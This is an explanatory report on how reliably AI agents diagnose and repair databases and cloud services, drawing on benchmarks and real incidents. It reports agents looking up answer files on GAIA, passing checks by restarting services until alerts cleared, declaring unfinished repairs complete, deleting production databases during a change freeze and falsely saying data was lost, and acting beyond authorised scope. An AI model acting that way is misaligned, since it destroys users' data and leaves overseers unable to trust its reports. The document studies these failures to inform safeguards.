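Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. They also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) per benchmark, and a different one might change the results. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) offers some support for their findings. It tested agents on scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, and found that success on a single run overstates reliability by 20 to 40 percent. But its agents' performance fell more steeply in the fault-tolerance test than in the robustness test, whereas the Princeton agents handled faults well. Fault tolerance is therefore probably further from being solved than the Princeton results alone would indicate.

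Faulty tasks can also make agents look worse than they are. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Removing them raised accuracy and improved predictability and safety for almost every agent, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. It did not reliably improve consistency or robustness, so faulty tasks don't explain those weaknesses. The smaller set makes the scores less precise, since each task counts for almost 4 percent of the total.

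On GAIA, by contrast, agents could sometimes look up the answers. In one case, the agent had access to a folder containing a file with the correct answer, and some agents went directly to websites that host the answer list. The researchers closed these loopholes for the final version.

Nobody measured people's consistency on the same tasks, which is a more serious gap for anyone choosing between a machine and an operator. The researchers note that people typically answer more than 90 percent of GAIA questions correctly, but they don't report how often one person gives the same answer twice. People can be inconsistent too, so an outcome consistency of 0.85 could be worse or better than that of an airline's human staff. Researchers could find out by giving employees disguised versions of the same request several weeks apart.

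An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability follows from capability only at or near perfection, and that agents are far from that on realistic work. More recent results support them, including Snorkel AI's ranking, in which the best agent passed 45.9 percent of 122 professional tasks.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability may be improving fast enough, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. The researchers doubt this will happen because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be as hard as going from 90 to 99. They also think agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 percent before unpredictable failures stop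 mattering.

Their expectation is plausible but untested, and it depends on how long each tenfold improvement takes. An agent that now fails 20 percent of the time would have to fail 200 times less often to succeed 99.9 percent of the time, which is about 2.3 tenfold improvements. That would take less than three years at one improvement a year and more than ten at one every five years. Current tests are also too small to confirm that an agent has reached the target. By the rule of three, confirming it would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, but running every GAIA task five times gives only 825.

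## AI agents running databases and cloud services

An agent that makes a mistake repairing a live database may destroy the data it was meant to protect, whereas one that answers a question wrongly can usually try again. Companies already let language-model agents work on databases and cloud services, and researchers have tested such agents on hundreds of deliberately broken systems. One of these tests also measured human operators on the same faults, which the Princeton study of agent reliability did not do.

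### What the operator has to do

The people who run these systems are usually database administrators or site reliability engineers, who keep large online services working. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, describe how they handle a failure. In slightly simplified form, the operator has to:

1. Notice that something is wrong, from alerts, graphs or users' complaints.
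2. Diagnose the fault by narrowing the search from the whole system to one component, and then to the cause.
3. Repair it without doing damage, for instance by correcting a setting, restarting a service or undoing a recent update.
4. Confirm that the system is healthy again and stays healthy.

The first step is a monitoring task and the third is a control task. Diagnosis is hard because the component that shows the symptoms often isn't the faulty one. Suppose an online shop's payment page keeps failing because another program has taken all the available database connections. Restarting the payment page may free a few connections and clear the errors for ten minutes, until the connections run out again. An operator who skips the fourth step would report this as a successful repair.

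### Database administrators against agents

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared human database administrators with eight automated systems on 106 faults in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. Six of the systems were general language models, and two were specialised database agents built on GPT-5.5. They worked on databases with live activity and had to find each fault's cause among thousands of measurements and logs. The researchers restored each database to the same starting state before every run.

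A repair counted as safe only if the agent kept to the safety constraints and either the database measurably recovered or the fault was gone. The administrators safely repaired about 99 of the 106 faults (93.4 percent), and the best automated system repaired about 19 (17.9 percent). The 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly 87 to 97 percent for the administrators and 12 to 26 percent for the best system, are too far apart for chance to explain the gap.

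| Result, all eight automated systems | Share of 848 runs |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 32.7% |
| Successful repair | 19.6% |
| Successful and safe repair | 12.4% |

Diagnosis was the biggest obstacle, since the systems misidentified the fault in two-thirds of runs. But even among successful repairs, 37 percent were unsafe (1 − 12.4 ÷ 19.6). Judging the systems only by whether the database recovered would therefore overestimate their rate of safe repair by more than half. They safely repaired 7.6 percent of the harder faults, compared with 19.6 percent of the easier ones.

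This is one of the fairest comparisons available between agents and operators because both faced the same faults, but each system attempted each fault only once, so its consistency is unknown. According to a survey of such tests in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), DBA-Bench checks for collateral damage without relying on an AI judge, but doesn't check the repair again after a wait or a restart. Some repairs that were counted as safe, whether made by people or agents, might therefore not have lasted.

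### Repairs after right and wrong diagnoses

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents understand what they are fixing. The researchers built 90 problems in applications that run on Kubernetes, software that manages the parts of an online service across a group of computers. An agent had up to 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis and then repair the system. It attempted each problem three times and was never told whether its diagnosis was right.

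The table gives the results without background disturbances. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Share of repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% | 20% |
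| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 76.2% | 34.6% | 16% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% | 32% |

A correct diagnosis helps, but agents that diagnosed the problem correctly still failed to repair the system between a tenth and a third of the time. Depending on the agent, between 16 and 32 percent of successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Some of these repairs were probably sound, because an agent could see that the failure persisted, drop its first theory and try again. Stratus with Sonnet made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. In other cases, the agent recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy without finding the cause.

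Repairs of the second kind are risky for the same reason that AECL's new microswitch design for the Therac-25 was. Nobody can tell whether a repair removed the cause without knowing what the cause was. Such repairs can also pass a weak test. In ITBench, an older benchmark, an agent could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting parts of the system until the alert cleared.

Real systems also produce small, harmless disturbances while something serious is wrong. When Clark and colleagues added some, such as brief network delays, every agent diagnosed fewer faults correctly. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found. In several cases, an agent investigating a harmless disturbance had evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit that disturbance.

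The agents' success rates dropped most on unfamiliar kinds of failure. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8 percent of problems taken from older benchmarks, but its success rate was 28.2 percent on 13 problems of new kinds. Codex fell from 57.8 to 15.4 percent. In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally returned read errors. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never proposed checking the disk.

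### Repairs that don't survive a restart

Fu and colleagues designed Incident-Arena to test whether an agent's repairs last. The agent has an hour for each of 20 tasks on three applications. After it declares that it has finished, simulated users keep sending requests for three minutes while the test measures errors and delays. The test also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact. A repair must pass every check to count as successful.

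The best configuration, a version of GPT-6 Astra set to reason at length, passed 64.3 percent of the time. The researchers sorted 1,948 failures from 3,000 attempts, and one failure could have several causes. (The pass rates they publish for each model imply about 1,860 failures, so the counts are approximate.)

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The fault, or damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
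| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy | 756 |
| The agent changed something it wasn't permitted to change | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

In two in five failures, the repair was in place when the agent declared success but didn't last. A test that ended at that moment would have missed these failures.

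Agents usually began well, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55 percent of attempts they carried out every action in the researchers' own solution, but only 59 percent of those attempts passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for instance while there was still a backlog of jobs or duplicate records remained. In nearly all the rest, the agent failed a safety check, often because it made a further change that undid its repair. Agents passed 70 percent of the time when they left a complete repair alone and 53 percent when they kept making changes.

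Models still failed most attempts when set to reason more. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2 percent at the lowest setting to 43.8 percent at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

The agents' reports that they had finished were also unreliable. On tasks with more than one fault, they made 595 partial repairs and declared 549 of them complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed. The final check therefore needs to come from separate measurements of the service rather than the agent's closing message.

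### Sixty faults in an hour

In all these tests, the agent knows that something is broken because someone has asked for a fix. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents received no such request. They ran an online service for 90 minutes while about 60 faults appeared at an increasing rate. On average, about six faults were active at a time, and each lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the test removed it. Every two minutes, the agent received the alert history and had 110 seconds to act. It had to work out for itself which alerts belonged together and which problems deserved attention.

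None of the ten methods tested fixed more than 2.4 percent of the faults while the faults were active. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts correctly and locating causes. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second with 33.5 and repaired about as many faults as any agent.

Having an agent intervene was not clearly better than doing nothing. In 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, users had more failed or slow requests than when nobody intervened. The worst combination led to 50 percent more such requests, and the best to 23 percent fewer.

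However, this test is weaker evidence about today's best agents than the repair figure suggests. Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and deliberately made the schedule harsher than a normal hour of operation. The few successful repairs typically took 7 to 13 minutes, about as long as a fault lasted. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service and eventually chose the right remedy, but the test removed the fault two minutes later, before the repair could take effect. No human team attempted the same schedule, and an engineer facing a new fault every minute would probably leave many unrepaired too.

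One agent that had handled none of the faults from start to finish did better under a lighter load, handling 6.7 percent in runs with ten faults and 16.7 percent in runs with five. Those runs differed in other ways too, so the lighter load may not be the only reason for the improvement. Still, an agent that copes with one incident at a time may fail when several happen together, which is also when its operators are busiest and least able to check its work.

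### Newer models and more favourable results

Most of these tests used models that are no longer the strongest. Incident-Arena is the most useful for judging progress because it tested older and newer models on the same tasks. Averaged over all reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 37 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The gains are large, but Incident-Arena's 20 tasks are too few to rank the two leading models reliably.

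The best system's 17.9 percent success rate on DBA-Bench is therefore probably out of date. The failure rate on Incident-Arena fell by about a third, from 63 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The same proportional drop on DBA-Bench would still leave the best system failing on about 53 percent of the faults, compared with 6.6 percent for the administrators. This is a rough illustration, since progress on one test may not carry over to another.

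*DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a newer database test, gave agents 454 faults in PostgreSQL and MySQL. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, also fell well short of full marks with a score of 56.24, and most agents scored below 45. The score covers how well the database runs after the repair and the quality of the agent's report, so it isn't the percentage of faults repaired. The researchers chose their test cases from those an older agent had handled worst, which makes the test harder than everyday work. They published no human score.

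Diagnosis alone is also difficult for AI agents. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports that every leading model it tried on a set of recorded incidents from IBM scored below 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 47 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46. Stronger models have since succeeded both.

The most encouraging result is for recurring faults. Li and colleagues built an agent that, like an experienced engineer, records how it resolves each incident. It writes a "playbook" with instructions for repairing that kind of fault and a small program to detect it. When the program detects a similar fault, the agent starts from the playbook instead of investigating from scratch. Across 11 applications, this cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52 percent. For comparison, Google has reported that a good playbook makes its human engineers about three times as fast.

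The design also keeps the agent from ending an incident simply by reporting that it is over. A separate part of the system writes the checks that define a healthy application. The part that repairs faults can't change those checks and has to keep working until they pass. The checks can still miss unforeseen problems.

These were test applications with faults that researchers had introduced. Amazon and Microsoft both sell agents for operating cloud services. To judge one, a buyer would need to know how many incidents it had handled, how many of its repairs lasted and how often it did harm, compared with engineers on similar incidents. Very little of this evidence has been published so far.

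### Deleted databases and the Kiro outage

The evidence from real systems consists mainly of accidents. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, describe three in which an agent deleted a company's production database, the one its customers were using:

- In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database during a declared freeze on changes, then told its user that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's own rollback feature restored it.
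- In February 2026, an agent moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club deleted its database along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from a copy they held internally.
- In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS deleted the storage that held both the database and its backups. The hosting provider had its own backups, and afterwards changed its system to delay deletions.

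The agents' instructions didn't prevent any of these deletions. In each case, a safeguard that the agent couldn't reach saved the data, just as circuits that the Therac-20's faulty software didn't control protected its patients. Three accidents aren't enough to calculate an error rate, and human operators also delete production databases.

In December 2025, an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they are spending. Employees told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured the access controls and given Kiro broader permissions than intended. It said the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with a person working by hand.

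Both accounts can be true, because the employees described what Kiro did and Amazon explained why it was able to do it. Amazon is right that access controls should limit the damage from a mistake, whoever makes it. But an engineer with the same excessive permissions might not have chosen to delete the environment, so the permissions don't rule out Kiro's judgment as a cause. To settle this, Amazon would need to show how often Kiro and the company's engineers each choose destructive repairs when they have the same permissions.

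In 2026, AI developers also disclosed that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope, and OpenAI shelved a planned release partly for this reason. Vague instructions make this behaviour more likely. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which coding agents given incomplete instructions went beyond what they were allowed to do in 56 to 68 percent of runs.

### Limiting the damage

Kaya and colleagues also measured what determines the damage when an agent makes a mistake. They gave small language models routine jobs that contained hazards, such as cleaning up a test area easily confused with the real one. In 9,468 trials on nine database systems, the models permanently lost protected data in up to 15 percent of trials, depending on the database. More than half of these losses affected only a backup copy. Loss rates varied about as much between databases as between models, whose rates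 ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 percent.

The databases differed largely because of which actions they let people undo. Apache Cassandra, which by default saves a copy before it empties or drops a table, had no permanent losses in 432 trials. The researchers also used a script, with no AI involved, to make 22 typical mistakes on four other databases. Each vendor's recommended basic backup procedure recovered all the protected data every time.

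Restricting permissions helped less consistently. The vendors' recommended restrictions prevented agents from deleting whole tables on most systems but still allowed them to delete individual rows, because ordinary applications need to do that. On four of the eight systems tested with restrictions, losses of original data hardly changed. An agent can do a lot of harm with the permissions its job requires, so the data also needs backups that the agent has no permission to delete.

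Agents did not reliably report their own mistakes. In at least 20 percent of the trials that caused damage, the agent left no usable account of it, usually because it ran out of turns before writing a report. These were small models. Stronger ones may make fewer mistakes and report them better, but a backup works whichever model made the mistake.

These results favour giving agents much more freedom to investigate than to make changes. In SREGym, 60 to 72 percent of the agents' tool calls were commands that only read information, and agents made about 19 to 28 of these before first attempting a repair. An agent could do this without risk of deleting anything, then propose a repair for an engineer to approve. This would prevent damage only if the engineer examined the proposal properly. Bainbridge's objection applies here too, since an engineer who hasn't followed the investigation may have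 little basis for rejecting its conclusion, especially during an urgent outage at night.

### AI assistants at nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry is more restrictive. In 2026, US nuclear plants adopted AI assistants for work with documents, but not for operating reactors. Supporters argue that document work is where an assistant saves the most time for the least risk. Staff spend many hours searching a plant's huge archives of procedures, maintenance records and regulatory filings. If the assistant finds the wrong document, a person can notice before anyone touches the equipment. Reactor controls and safety systems need software whose behaviour engineers can predict and analyse in advance, which they can't yet do for a language model.

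Critics object that documents and operation are less separate than they sound, because plant workers act on the documents. If an assistant leaves a step out of a summary or cites an outdated procedure, a worker who trusts it can repeat the mistake on the equipment. They also worry that success with searches will lead plants to use AI for more important decisions, or to employ fewer people who know the procedures well enough to spot an error. Writing the document is also part of safety analysis, since engineers often discover a hazard while trying to explain why the plant is safe.

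Both sides have a point, and whether the assistant can be trusted depends on how well staff check its work. As a made-up example, suppose an assistant answers 500 questions a day and gets 1 percent wrong. If staff catch 95 percent of those errors, one wrong answer gets through about every four days. If automation bias reduces the share they catch to 60 percent, two get through every day. The assistant makes the same number of errors in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from staff catching fewer of them. Most of the missed errors would do no harm, because plants have other checks.

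If a plant requires the assistant to link each answer to the passage it came from, the reader can quickly check whether the passage supports the answer. But the link won't show whether the assistant has overlooked a second document that changes the procedure, so for safety-related work someone still has to search the official records independently.
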